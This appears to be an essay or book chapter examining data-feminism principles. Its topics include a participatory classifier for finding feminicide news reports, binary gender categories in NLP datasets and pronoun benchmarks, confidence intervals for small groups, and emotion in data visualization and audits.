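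María Salguero, a geophysicist, has mapped killings in Mexico since 2016, mainly from news reports. Northeastern University describes Salguero spending hours each day finding and verifying cases. The resulting database showed that the official figures were too low, according to *Data Justice Stories* (2022), a collection of case studies. In *Data activism against feminicide*, Cruxên, Jungs de Almeida and D'Ignazio (2023) reported finding more than 180 initiatives worldwide that produce data on gender-related violence. They wrote that states undercount because some laws leave out killings of transgender women or killings in public places, and because officials misclassify deaths or fail to investigate them.

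A classifier can help with this work because activists find many cases by reading the news, which takes a lot of time and exposes them to accounts of violent deaths day after day. For the Data Against Feminicide project, D'Ignazio and colleagues interviewed ten groups, then designed two tools with activists. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places and dates in an article. The other searches the news and emails each group the likely cases.

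Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) described the machine learning side of the project in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*. They argued that most fairness research audits existing systems, and wanted to apply feminist and participatory methods from the start. Activists helped define the problem and choose the articles used to train the models.

### How the classifier works

Each group chooses keywords, a region and a language. The email system searches several news services every day, including Media Cloud, an academic project that follows more than 60,000 sources. A classifier then estimates the probability that each matching article reports a feminicide. The system keeps articles that score above a threshold, normally 0.75, and tries to group those about the same killing so that activists do not have to read the same story repeatedly.

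For the 2021 pilot the team used logistic regression, which Dogan (2022) describes in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*. The method adds up weighted evidence from the text and turns the total, *z*, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an article needs a total of about 1.1 to reach the 0.75 threshold. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues report in *News as Data for Activists* that the default English and Spanish models were each trained on only about 400 hand-labelled articles.

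On 74 articles kept out of training, the pilot model was 81% accurate and found 93% of the relevant articles (its recall). It made 14 mistakes, of which at most four were missed articles and at least ten were false alarms. That is probably the right balance for this task, since an activist can discard an irrelevant article in seconds but may never learn about a death that the model missed. A test on 74 articles is still a rough guide, and the daily news contains a far larger share of irrelevant stories.

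The number of stories left to read varies by project. Women Count USA chose a broad search that matches roughly 15,000 stories a day, and the classifier keeps 0.94% of them, or about 140. For Mumalá, which monitors Argentina, it keeps 9% of some 800 stories, or about 70.

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. In weekly surveys they rated, from 1 to 5, whether the tools had made their work easier or less taxing. The average was 2.55 for a group tracking missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls, 2.75 for one tracking deaths of Black women involving police, and 2.83 for one tracking killings of Black women in general. The other four groups, which tracked all feminicides, averaged 3.86. The averages are uncertain with so few groups, but all three low scores came from groups tracking Black or Indigenous victims. Some weeks these groups received no relevant articles,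 and at other times they had to sort through many irrelevant ones.

Dogan suggests that the training set may have included too few articles about such victims and that the general search may have missed them. Journalists also write less about these killings, often leave out a victim's race, and misgender trans victims, so the words the model would need to learn from are missing. The team responded with new datasets and combined models. To find police killings of women, for instance, the team used one model to pick out articles about police violence and another, trained only on such articles, to separate feminicides from other cases. Bhargava and colleagues report, without giving figures, that these models returned a much higher share of relevant articles. The models still cannot find stories that never enter the system, including those that many Black and Indigenous outlets publish through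 Facebook, text messages or PDFs.

Adoption is the project's strongest result. By 2022 the team had set up 26 groups, whose projects together processed about 100,000 stories a day. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported finding 38 cases in one week from sources Wilcox had never seen. These reports are good evidence that activists find the tool useful, though nobody measured how many cases the groups would have found anyway. The system was also fragile, delivering nothing for more than three months when Media Cloud broke down. Yuce (2026), reviewing D'Ignazio's 2024 book *Counting Feminicide*, asks how such tools can outlast academic grants.

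Ars Electronica, an arts organization that gave the project an honorary mention, reports design work with five Brazilian human rights groups and a Swahili model in development with Femicide Count Kenya. Northeastern University now offers similar alerts to groups that monitor mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalization of pregnancy.

### What the activists refused

In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, D'Ignazio said the team had first imagined a system that would find cases, verify them and enter them straight into a database. The activists did not want this because they saw themselves as witnesses and considered the emotional burden an important part of the work. Full automation would also have required a single definition of feminicide, but definitions vary among both laws and activists. The system therefore finds articles, and a person decides whether each death counts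 as feminicide.

Yuce writes that the tools do not promise prediction, scale or automation. This is true of the highlighter, but the alerts predict the relevance of a very large number of articles every day. The activists accepted automation for the search but refused it for the judgment, and designers in other fields could do the same.

The team has since raised the question of refusal more directly. Between December 2024 and October 2025, it brought together 79 people from 35 countries to label news articles for harmful and responsible reporting of gender-related violence. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên et al., 2026) explains that the organizers wanted participants to consider tools that might help journalists, and also whether AI should have any role in their work at all.

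### Māori speech recognition and the option not to build

Klein and D'Ignazio give another example of challenging power, an Indigenous-led project in New Zealand to train a speech-to-text system that would help revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. Such systems learn from recordings matched with transcripts, which companies have little commercial reason to collect for a language with relatively few speakers. Klein and D'Ignazio do not report how accurate the system is or how many people use it. They value the project mainly because people with a stake in the language lead it and decide what the technology is for.

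They add that collecting more data can hurt people, because those who would gain most from being counted may also be the most endangered by it. Before any project begins, they want researchers and the affected communities to ask whether a technical solution is appropriate, and to be free to reject AI.

The fullest statement of refusal as an option is the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, which Cifor, Garcia and colleagues (2019) wrote after a workshop at the University of Michigan. Each of its ten articles pairs a refusal with a commitment. For example, the *Manifest-No* refuses the indefinite use of data about people and commits to laying datasets to rest when they no longer serve the people they describe. It also refuses work "about minoritized people" and commits to working with and for them. The tenth article commits signatories to entering compromised places such as universities and industry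 to change them, so refusal here does not mean withdrawal. The *Manifest-No* also recognizes that not everyone can refuse safely, which puts more of the responsibility on people who can.

Refusing to build a system doesn't guarantee that nobody else will. Google dropped its work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to improve drone strikes, after its employees protested. The programme continued, and the software company Palantir took on work for it. Refusal can keep a researcher from taking part in harm and may delay a system, but preventing one usually takes a law or a refusal by everyone able to build it.

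### Are AI models "status quo machines"?

Klein and D'Ignazio also argue that AI has a built-in tendency to preserve existing power. They call both predictive AI, which estimates things such as a defendant's risk, and generative AI, which produces text or images, "status quo machines". This is mainly because models learn from a past full of structural inequality, and because generative models favour likely output from the centre of a probability distribution.

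There is good evidence of bias in language models, and Klein and D'Ignazio cite studies that found it against women, Muslims, and racial and ethnic minorities. They cite no measurement for their claim about the centre of the distribution, but the effect is plausible. Suppose a model completing a sentence about a surgeon gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. If the software always picks the most likely word, every surgeon will be a man, which exaggerates the pattern the model learned. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, 40% of the surgeons will be women. Developers often choose a setting in between. Squaring the probabilities before drawing, for example, gives 0.36 and 0.16, or 69% men and 31% women after rescaling. The sameness of the output therefore depends partly on settings that developers can change, though even the most neutral setting only reproduces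 the 60–40 split.

The phrase "status quo machines" is wrong as a general claim about AI. By 2026 AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that no human had proved, so the proofs can't have been in their training data. Mathematics suits this kind of discovery because a proof can be checked regardless of what people believed before, so a model can try many unlikely ideas and keep one that works.

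The social claim is much stronger. When a model predicts who will reoffend or fall behind on rent, developers usually judge it against records of arrests and evictions, which unequal treatment helped to produce. A more capable model will match those records more closely. Its mathematical skill does not correct the problem, because the records define what counts as a correct answer.

Even so, people can use a model trained on the past to challenge the status quo. The first feminicide classifier helped some groups find deaths that their governments had not counted. But it learned from news coverage that neglected Black and Indigenous women, and it worked poorly for the groups tracking their deaths. Klein and D'Ignazio make a similar qualification, quoting Wendy Chun's point that climate models predict the future so that people can change it. They also mention Wonyoung So's work, which uses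 algorithms to compare ways of closing the wealth gap between Black and white families in the United States.

### Does the principle impose a political programme?

A scientist could accept these examples and still object that the second principle asks researchers to adopt a political programme. D'Ignazio and Klein agree that their approach is political, "because all systems are political". They argue that calls to keep politics out help powerful people stay in power, and that only those whose existence does not challenge the status quo can ignore politics. The redlining map supports their argument because it looked like a technical assessment of risk but helped keep home ownership, and the wealth that came with it, in white hands.

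Their reply establishes less than the principle requires. COMPAS has political effects whatever its designers believe, so they can't escape responsibility by calling their work technical, but that doesn't mean they must share D'Ignazio and Klein's politics. The 2024 paper describes capitalism as dependent on unequal power and recommends "anticapitalist models" as guides. A researcher could be appalled by COMPAS's errors and want a better score, or no score, without accepting either position. People in the neighbourhoods most affected may also disagree, since some will worry more about wrongful detention and others about crime.

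D'Ignazio and Klein want designers to start from the assumption that oppression is the problem. This also poses a risk to the research, because people who assume a cause may stop looking for others. The best protection is to let opponents check the work. Northpointe could dispute ProPublica's conclusion because the journalists had made clear which errors they were counting, and an official who doubts an activist's list of feminicides can look up the news reports case by case.

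## Rethinking binaries and hierarchies in data categories

Before anyone can count people or train a model on them, someone has to decide what kinds of people there are. D'Ignazio and Klein ask researchers to question that decision. They start with gender because many datasets record it as one of two values, which leaves out nonbinary people.

The answer options on a form can affect decisions made by people who have never seen it. If a form offers two boxes, a programmer may store the answers in a column as 0 and 1. People who fit neither box have to tick a wrong one or leave the question blank, and many statistical programs discard rows with blanks unless the analyst intervenes. A model trained to predict the column can then output only 0 or 1.

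*Data Feminism* uses Facebook's form as an example. In 2014 the company began to offer users more than fifty descriptions of their gender, but the communications researcher Rena Bivens found that its software still sorted these users into male or female for advertisers.

When a passenger steps into an airport body scanner, an officer presses a button for male or female. The software compares the passenger's body with a statistical norm for that sex and highlights the places where they differ, and officers search the passenger there. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is trans and nonbinary, triggers an alert either way, at the groin if the officer presses "female" and at the chest if the officer presses "male". Better training for officers wouldn't help, because neither button is right for Costanza-Chock.

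### How a binary can hide a hierarchy

D'Ignazio and Klein also argue that binaries often hide hierarchies. "Man" and "woman" look like equal options on a form, but men have usually been treated as the standard and women as the exception. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) gives the example of "politician" and "female politician", where only the woman's gender is stated.

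*Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) explains the effect with ideas from queer studies, the humanities field that examines norms of gender and sexuality. A binary presents its two terms as mirror images, which conceals the difference in power between them and makes anything outside the pair hard to represent. Calado applies this idea to a 2016 method for removing gender bias from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. For example, the method adjusts the vector for "babysit" until it is equally far from those for "grandmother" and "grandfather". The method worked by its own measure, but Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg later found that it had mostly hidden the bias.

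Calado attributes the failure to treating bias as a quantity to balance between two sexes. A simpler technical explanation is that the method corrected one direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and traces of the stereotype remained in the others.

### Gender in language research

*Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) reviewed 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. Most of the papers did not question the division of gender into two categories. The review covered 126 papers collected in 2020 and a random sample of 50 newer ones added in 2021.

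Of the 126 papers in the first group, 118 (93.6%) considered only men and women, and seven gave too little information for the reviewers to tell what they meant by gender. Only one clearly went beyond those two categories. In the second group, 41 of 50 papers (82%) considered only men and women. The fall is probably real, although the two rounds gathered papers in different ways. The share of papers that never clearly explained what they meant by gender barely changed, from 49.2% in the first group to 48% in the second.

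About a fifth of the first group and a third of the second acknowledged that gender is not binary, often in a footnote, and used two categories anyway. One team did so "to be compatible with existing datasets". This is reasonable for a single paper because results on a shared dataset are easier to compare, but when every paper does it, the old categories stay in use.

Many of the studies inferred gender from evidence such as names, pronouns or profile photographs. Stańczak and Augenstein point out that Andrea is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English and German. Other studies matched pairs of words that supposedly differ only in gender, including "bachelor" and "spinster", though only the second is an insult. One widely reused list counts "uterus" and "testosterone" as gendered by definition. Some papers called the sentence "he gave birth" meaningless, although some trans men give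 birth.

The same assumption shaped a widely used test of coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In *Mind the GAP*, Webster and colleagues (2018) built a dataset of 8,908 pairs of pronouns and names from Wikipedia. Each example has two people of the same gender, so a system can't find the answer by matching "she" to the only woman. Unlike earlier collections, the dataset also contains as many women as men. This was an improvement for women, but the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) criticizes the restriction to two genders. GAP does not test whether a system can handle "they" for one person.

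*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) tested coreference systems on 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about nonbinary people and fan fiction used with the writers' permission. Of the pronouns in these documents, 35% were "they" and 18% were neopronouns such as "xe" and "ze". The systems detected at least 95% of "he" and "she" pronouns and about 90% of "they", but only about 13% of neopronouns, and two of the systems detected no neopronouns at all.

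Volunteers can also introduce errors when they create data. In *"I'm" Lost in Translation*, Seaborn and Kim (2023) examined 255,675 pairs of English and Japanese sentences from Tatoeba, a public collection of translations. They sorted pronouns into masculine, feminine and ambiguous, and found that the categories matched in only 57% of pairs. When the English sentence had only ambiguous pronouns, the Japanese sentence had only masculine pronouns in about 11,200 pairs and only feminine pronouns in 96.

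These figures overstate the errors. In about two thirds of the mismatches, the English sentence has an ambiguous pronoun and the Japanese version has no pronoun, which is normal because Japanese often omits them. Seaborn and Kim's "ambiguous" group includes "I" and "you". Their masculine list has 21 entries, including *boku*, a word for "I" used mainly by men and boys, while their feminine list has three. A translator who chose *boku* for "I" added a gender that the English lacked, and the imbalance is too large to dismiss, but many of these cases concern the imagined speaker and don't misgender anyone.

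### Testing newer language models

Newer models are much better at using the pronouns they are given. In MISGENDERED, a 2023 test, the model is given a person's pronouns and fills in a blank in a sentence about that person. Models at the time were right 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with five models available in July 2025. GPT-4o scored above 95% on every neopronoun, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 92.9% and 100%.

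The model DeepSeek-V3 scored only 1.2% on the neopronoun "vi", but it also scored only 21.0% on "he", so it was failing at the task in general. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it scored at least 72% on every pronoun.

Tang and colleagues also reversed the task by giving models a name and a pronoun and asking for the person's gender. Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" for 98.5% of the people called "he" who had men's names, but for only 41.7% of those with women's names, so the name often outweighed the pronoun. Even with a third category, the answer key can be as rigid as a binary one, because it treats everyone called "he" as male and everyone called "xe" as nonbinary. Devinney and colleagues warn that people who share a pronoun do not all share a gender. In the *Proceedings of the 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025), Marie Flesch and Heather Burnett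 describe online posts by nonbinary French speakers, some of whom wrote consistently in one grammatical gender. Software that infers gender from grammar would misclassify those writers.

In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested 22 models on 11 sets of pronouns. They gave each model an opening that used one set, let it continue, and counted how many of its pronouns matched. The best model, Claude 4, averaged 75%. This is lower than in the fill-in-the-blank test, probably because the model had no list of forms to copy from and was free to write about other people.

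Shan and colleagues also gave models sentences that didn't specify a person's pronouns, such as "My friend is a doctor". No model produced a neopronoun. For occupations, models rarely used "they" more than 10% of the time, and Claude 4 used "she" 72% of the time and "he" 26%. The researchers suggest that developers have overcorrected an older bias towards men.

Their index averages seven scores, and at least two have odd consequences. The score for occupations compares the share of each pronoun set with an equal share. Shan and colleagues leave out "they" here, so there are ten sets and an equal share is 0.1. A model that used "he" for half the friends and "she" for the other half would score 1 − [2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² + 8 × (0 − 0.1)²], or 0.6. To score 1, it would have to use "thon", a pronoun hardly anyone uses, for a tenth of the friends. The score for following pronouns is 1/(1 + *s*/*m*),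 where *m* is the average accuracy across the pronoun sets and *s* is the standard deviation. A model that was right 20% of the time on every set would have *s* = 0 and a perfect score. The separate results are therefore more useful than the index.

Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, doubts that a test can sort statements into stereotypes and non-stereotypes. The StereoSet dataset includes the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" and labels "soft" a stereotype and "determined" an anti-stereotype. Devinney argues that "determined" belongs to another stereotype, in which women must be tireless achievers. "Soft" is also a stereotype mainly of white and East Asian women, whereas Black women more often face the stereotype of being strong or angry. A developer who trained a model to replace "soft" with "strong" could therefore make its portrayal of Black women worse.

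Devinney wants dataset makers to report who did the labelling, since people outside a group may miss stereotypes about it, and to revisit old tests as meanings change. *Power(ful) Associations* is an opinion paper and does not offer a replacement score, though a developer comparing two models still needs some measure, even a crude one. Devinney sensibly accepts that attempts to remove stereotypes will only partly succeed and will work best in systems built for one purpose.

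According to *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025), most studies of gender bias compare cisgender women and men (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth), while work on everyone else appears separately under an LGBTQIA+ label. In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 of these separate papers. About 30% concerned pronouns, 76.7% covered English, and few involved the people they were about. Every paper that dealt specifically with queerness used a fixed list of identities.

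### The paradox of exposure

Adding categories to a dataset can put the people they describe at risk. D'Ignazio and Klein use the term "paradox of exposure" for the danger that counting poses to the people who most need to be counted. Nonbinary patients need their own category in a health survey if they are to use it to show that doctors treat them badly, but that category also identifies them to anyone who steals the file or obtains it by court order. Klein and D'Ignazio note that personal data have been used in legal action against people seeking abortions in the United States, where states have also restricted medical care for trans people.

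Speech technology has the same problem. Few collections of recordings identify queer speakers, so researchers can't easily check whether speech recognition works equally well for them. But Weber and colleagues warn that publishing such labels puts the speakers' privacy at risk. One German collection uses podcasts and videos by people who already describe themselves publicly as queer. This avoids outing anyone, but it leaves out those who have the most reason to hide.

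Some people reject classification altogether. Weber and colleagues describe refusals such as declining to state a gender on a form or using deliberately ambiguous language, and say that current NLP systems leave little room for such refusals. Refusal protects the individual but makes a small group even smaller in the data.

### Sixty people in ten thousand

In an invented example, a survey asks 10,000 randomly chosen workers whether anyone has harassed them at work in the past year. Of the 5,000 women, 1,000 (20%) say yes, as do 494 of the 4,940 men (10%) and 24 of the 60 nonbinary people (40%).

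The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* among *n* people is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. The analyst has three options for the 60 people.

| Option | Group in the results | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Men and women together (9,940) | 15.0% | 14.3% to 15.7% |
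| Merge them with women | Women and nonbinary people (5,060) | 20.2% | 19.1% to 21.3% |
| Report them separately | Nonbinary people (60) | 40.0% | 27.6% to 52.4% |

Dropping the 60 nonbinary people barely changes the overall rate, which is 15.2% with them included, so a reader could not detect the problem from the published figure. Merging them with women creates a category whose label implies that its rate describes nonbinary people, but women make up 98.8% of the group and the result is almost exactly the women's rate. Despite the narrow interval, a reader who applied the merged rate to nonbinary people would be wrong by about 20 points.

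The separate figure for nonbinary workers is much less precise, but it is the only one that shows how their rate differs from women's. Even the lower end of its interval is above the women's rate. (Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small groups, gives an interval of about 29% to 53%.) The survey can therefore support the claim that nonbinary workers face more harassment than women, but not that their rate is exactly twice as high.

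Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many nonbinary respondents, or 240. A margin of three points either way requires about 1,020, and a random sample would need some 170,000 workers to include that many. A survey office can instead deliberately recruit extra nonbinary respondents, or combine several years of answers to the same question if the rate is fairly stable. If 20 of the 60 respondents declined to state their gender, the margin would grow from 12 points to 15. The estimate would also be biased if the people who declined were those with the most to fear.

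Data on small groups are also easily distorted by other people's mistakes. If 0.3% of the men and women ticked the nonbinary box by mistake, they would add about 30 people to that group. Half of a recorded group of 60 would then be there in error, and the confidence interval would not account for it. The same 30 errors would hardly affect results for a group of 5,000 women.

The same small numbers make people easy to identify. A table of results by ten regions and six age groups has 60 cells, with 83 women in an average cell but only one nonbinary person. A manager who knows that a nonbinary employee took part could find the cell for the employee's region and age group and see their answer. Leaving nonbinary people out of the table does not hide their answers if the office also publishes the total, because readers can subtract the other groups from it (1,518 − 1,000 − 494 = 24).

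Statistical offices often protect respondents by rounding, but this distorts the figures for small groups most. Rounding to the nearest ten leaves a count of 1,000 women who said yes unchanged, but it turns 24 nonbinary people into 20 and lowers their rate from 40% to 33%. Publishing only a national figure for the smallest groups is usually a better compromise, though it hides any region where the problem is worse.

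### The case for keeping two categories

Gloria Champine's successful bar chart at NASA compared men with women, as do the standard measures of the gender pay gap. *Gender Shades* used two gender labels to find errors in commercial gender classifiers. A researcher could reasonably object that discrimination between men and women cannot be measured without those categories, and that changing the gender question makes this year's figures incomparable with last year's.

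The first half of the objection is right, but it is an argument for including "man" and "woman" as categories, not for excluding others. The importance of the second half depends on how many people would choose the new option. In the invented survey, suppose that last year's form had two boxes and all 60 nonbinary people ticked "woman". The women's rate would have been 20.2% instead of 20.0%. If they had all ticked "man", the men's rate would have been 10.4% instead of 10.0%. Both differences are smaller than the margins of error, so a third option would barely change the comparison between men and women. If many more people would choose the new option, the office can give the old question to a random half of its respondents for a year and measure the effect of the change.

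Another approach is to let people describe themselves. Devinney and colleagues endorse the researcher Brian Larson's guideline that self-identification should be the "gold standard" whenever a study assigns people to gender categories. An open text box respects the respondent, but an analyst must still group the answers before counting them, so classification happens after people respond. Offering a short list with a write-in option, and publishing the rule for grouping the written answers, keeps that step visible.

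Collecting several fields helps when one column has been used to record different facts. An employer who underpays women acts on who they think is a woman, so a study of pay may need to know how others see a worker as well as how the worker identifies. A two-value column might even be the right way to record how others see the worker. A clinic that invites patients for cervical screening needs to know who has a cervix. But extra fields bring back the paradox of exposure. A file that holds both a person's gender and the sex recorded at birth reveals who is trans, so each field needs its own justification.

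A new category also needs enough data. When Devinney and colleagues studied gendered language in a collection of news articles, they created a category for people who were neither men nor women. It contained mostly references to mixed groups, because the articles included little or nothing about nonbinary people. They noticed the mismatch because they had written down what the category was supposed to mean, and they found a different collection of texts.

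Sometimes the best choice is to drop a category. An airport scanner has to find weapons, and the passenger's gender mattered only because the software used it to decide what an ordinary body looked like. In 2022 the US Transportation Security Administration announced that it would replace the software with a version that does not require the officer to select a gender.

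## Elevating emotion and embodiment as sources of knowledge

The third principle is that researchers should treat what people know from feeling and from living in a body as knowledge. D’Ignazio and Klein oppose a belief common in technical work, that a good analyst stays detached, keeps feelings out of the presentation and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. They see the split between reason and emotion as another binary that hides a hierarchy, because an old stereotype assigns reason to men and emotion to women.

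This belief has shaped the rules for drawing charts. In the 1980s the graphics expert Edward Tufte proposed the data-ink ratio, the share of a chart's ink that represents data, and advised designers to keep it high. He was suspicious of decoration such as background colours and icons, which lower the ratio.

### Two ways to show gun deaths

D’Ignazio and Klein compare a plain bar chart from the *Washington Post* with an animation by the design firm Periscopic. The animation covers 11,419 people killed by guns in the United States in 2013. It starts slowly with one life, then adds the rest, and grey lines stand for the "stolen years" that each person might have lived. The designers estimated those years from demographic information and documented their method, according to Immerse's *What Role Does Emotion Play in Data Visualization?*

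*Data Feminism* describes the *Post* chart as representing deaths, but the caption describes it as a count of "active shooter" incidents between 2000 and 2015. The two graphics therefore differ in subject as well as tone, and a reader who finds Periscopic's more moving may be responding to its larger toll. A fairer comparison would show the same deaths in both styles.

Alberto Cairo, who writes about visualization, asked whether the public would realize that professionals had shaped Periscopic's data to support a cause. D'Ignazio and Klein reply that plain charts also persuade, and that readers are less likely to notice when they do. Their best example is a pair of *New York Times* graphics about the US jobs report of September 2012. The one drawn from the Democrats' perspective uses a downward arrow to show that unemployment was falling. The one from the Republicans' perspective uses a line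 at 8% to show that it had stayed high for three years. Both are accurate, and either could have been published alone as a neutral chart.

### What the experiments tested

Data Feminism says that researchers are "proving by experiment" that emotion, embodiment and novel forms help people to understand and remember data. The experiments it cites support a narrower claim. In 2010 Scott Bateman and colleagues found that people read decorated charts, such as bar charts in the form of monsters, as accurately as plain ones, and remembered the decorated charts better two to three weeks later. Michelle Borkin and colleagues also found that novel designs were more memorable. These findings are good reasons to doubt Tufte's rule, but decorating a chart with a monster is different from conveying grief, and a memorable chart can also make a false impression last.

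Jessica Hullman and colleagues tested understanding more directly by showing people an animation of simulated results, one at a time. If a candidate leads in about seven of every ten frames, a viewer who can't read an error bar can still see that the candidate's chance of winning is about 70%. People judged probabilities better from these animations than from standard charts of uncertainty.

On election night in 2016, the *New York Times* did something similar with a jittering needle on a gauge. Some readers hated it, and one called it "irresponsible". D'Ignazio and Klein defend the needle and suspect that the election result upset readers more than the design did. But as they explain, the needle moved only between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the simulations, leaving out half of the simulated outcomes. Early on, it stayed entirely on Hillary Clinton's side, although a chart on the same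 page showed a Donald Trump victory in the band between 5% and 25%. Anyone who went by the feeling the needle gave would have thought Clinton more likely to win than the forecast indicated.

An emotive presentation can also distort a simple count. In *A Sort of Joy*, a performance based on the records of 123,951 works at New York's Museum of Modern Art, men recite artists' first names, starting with the names that appear on the most works. More than three minutes pass before a woman says "Mary". The audience feels the imbalance, but the order also depends on how varied the names are. Suppose men and women had each made 100 works, with the men's spread evenly over five names and the women's over 20. Each man's name would have 20 works and each woman's name five, so the audience would hear every man's name first despite the equal totals.

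D'Ignazio and Klein also praise a map that uses the authority of a view from above, so they do not treat emotional charts as always better. The map, by the Potawatomi cartographer Margaret Pearce, shows Indigenous place names in Canada. Pearce copied the folds and the 1:5,000,000 scale of the government's own map. The scale also kept the exact location of each site private.

### Is detachment more objective?

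According to the philosophical argument behind the principle, whoever makes a dataset has to choose what to count and how to sort it. Those choices reflect the makers' position, because people in different circumstances notice different things. If the makers don't disclose their position, readers may mistake a partial view for a complete one, which Haraway called the "god trick". By this reasoning, makers who state their position give a more objective account than makers who hide it.

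The first step is hard to dispute. The second is only partly true, since the same four *Times* designers made both jobs charts, so their backgrounds can't explain the difference. The last step depends on what the makers disclose. D'Ignazio and Klein state their gender, race, class and other characteristics in the book, which may help readers guess what the two of them have missed. But a sceptical reader of the gun chart would learn more from Periscopic's notes on how it estimated lifespans than from a description of the designers.

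The opposing view is the value-free ideal of science. In its strongest form, it allows scientists to have feelings and politics, and it lets values guide the choice of question, rule out cruel experiments and decide what people do with the results. It excludes values only from judging whether the evidence supports a claim, because hoping that something is true is not a reason to believe it. This rule allows people who disagree about politics to rely on the same findings. It also protects people with little power, as when Gloria Champine's bar chart gave a NASA director figures instead of a complaint. That nobody fully lives up to the ideal is a poor objection, since people can still get closer to it.

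Harding's reply, "strong objectivity", is that scrutiny should start earlier than the ideal requires, because impartial tests can miss an assumption that all the scientists share. D'Ignazio and Klein give the example of heart disease, which researchers studied mostly in men until cardiologists such as Nieca Goldberg argued that it develops differently in women. A defender of the ideal could say that ordinary standards already forbid generalizing from men to everyone. Harding could answer that those standards did little good until somebody asked about women. Her reply shows that impartial testing is not enough, but it gives no reason to abandon such testing.

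A harder problem for the ideal of value-free science is deciding how much evidence is enough, because the answer depends on which mistake is worse. A lower threshold for the feminicide alerts would find more deaths but waste more of the activists' time, and facts about the articles can't settle where to set it. Defenders of the ideal usually reply that scientists should report the probability and let others choose the threshold. This works for the alerts, but less well for the training data, where someone first had to decide whether each ambiguous death counted as a feminicide. Science probably can't do without values entirely, but that doesn't make a strong feeling about a claim evidence for it.

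### What one person's experience can establish

Joy Buolamwini's research on face analysis began with an art project, a mirror that detected the viewer's face and displayed an animal or an inspiring person. As she recalls in *Fighting the "Coded Gaze"*, the software struggled to detect her own face but worked when she put on the white mask, and she decided to find out why.

Buolamwini's experience raised questions, and it was also evidence for a modest claim, that the software does not work on every face. One failure is enough to show that, but it gives very little information about how often the software fails. If Buolamwini had been a randomly chosen dark-skinned woman, one failure in one trial would give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of 2.5% to 100%, using the exact method for small samples. The rates had to come from *Gender Shades*. Her test with the mask could not identify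 the cause either, since the mask differed from her face in shape as well as colour.

People are the best witnesses to some facts, such as how a label felt or whether anyone asked their permission. Their testimony is weaker evidence about causes or about other people. In *I Am Human, Just Like You*, Le (2024) used the principles of data feminism to analyse their own experience of autism and ADHD, and did not claim to speak for anyone else. But Le also drew general conclusions, for example that disability is a moment of friction between a person's abilities and their surroundings. Other researchers can treat these conclusions as proposals to test.

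Experience becomes stronger evidence when people pool it. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes how users who suspected that YouTube's software was unfairly removing advertising income from LGBTQ+ videos shared their experiences on Twitter and Patreon. Together they could detect a pattern and propose explanations for it. People with a grievance are more likely to join such a group, so its reports are better for showing that a problem exists than for measuring it.

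### Evocative audits

In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, Buolamwini (2022) distinguishes two ways of exposing a faulty system. An algorithmic audit measures errors across many cases, as *Gender Shades* did. An evocative audit shows what the errors mean to the people they affect, and it needs a "counter-demo", a demonstration of failure that others can witness, such as the one with the white mask. Buolamwini argues that metrics alone leave out the harm to people and don't necessarily lead anyone to act.

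The thesis's main example is Buolamwini's *AI, Ain't I A Woman?* (2018), a spoken poem about how AI systems label famous Black women. Literary Hub's *AI, Ain't I a Woman?*, an extract from Buolamwini's 2023 book, explains how she made it. She collected well-known photographs, and her research intern, Deborah Raji, ran them through several companies' systems. Buolamwini then recorded her screen as she uploaded pictures to the companies' public demos. Google's system labelled Sojourner Truth, the abolitionist and women's rights campaigner, a "gentleman". Other results labelled Serena Williams male and a photograph of a school-aged Michelle Obama "toupee".

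Buolamwini compares this with Steve Jobs's product launches, which used carefully chosen examples to show what a phone could do, while she chose examples to show what the systems could not do. That is a fair reply to advertising, but because the examples were selected, the poem cannot show how common the failures were. Sojourner Truth died in 1883, and a failure on a nineteenth-century photograph is weak evidence of how a system performs on modern ones.

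The poem is much stronger alongside the error rates in *Gender Shades*. Zuckerman (2021), Buolamwini's thesis adviser, wrote in *Hope and Joy* that an evocative audit is hard to generalize from because it has "an N of one", but gave this kind of audit much of the credit for the fame of *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini reports that the study and the poem together reached more than a million people, but this combined figure doesn't show how much the poem added.

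Other artists have taken up the approach. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) describes an installation about "emotion AI", software that infers feelings from faces. The installation tracks a visitor's face, assigns an emotion and labels the visitor compliant or noncompliant. Shen did not analyse audience responses, so it is unclear whether visitors leave with a better understanding of such software.

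### Anger in an audit

Official audit procedures rarely mention auditors' emotions. For *Feeling fixes* (2022), Keyes and Austin kept journals of their emotions while they investigated the HRT Transgender Dataset. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington had built it from YouTube videos in which 38 trans people documented the effects of hormone therapy. The dataset contained more than a million images and was intended to help facial recognition systems track people whose faces had changed.

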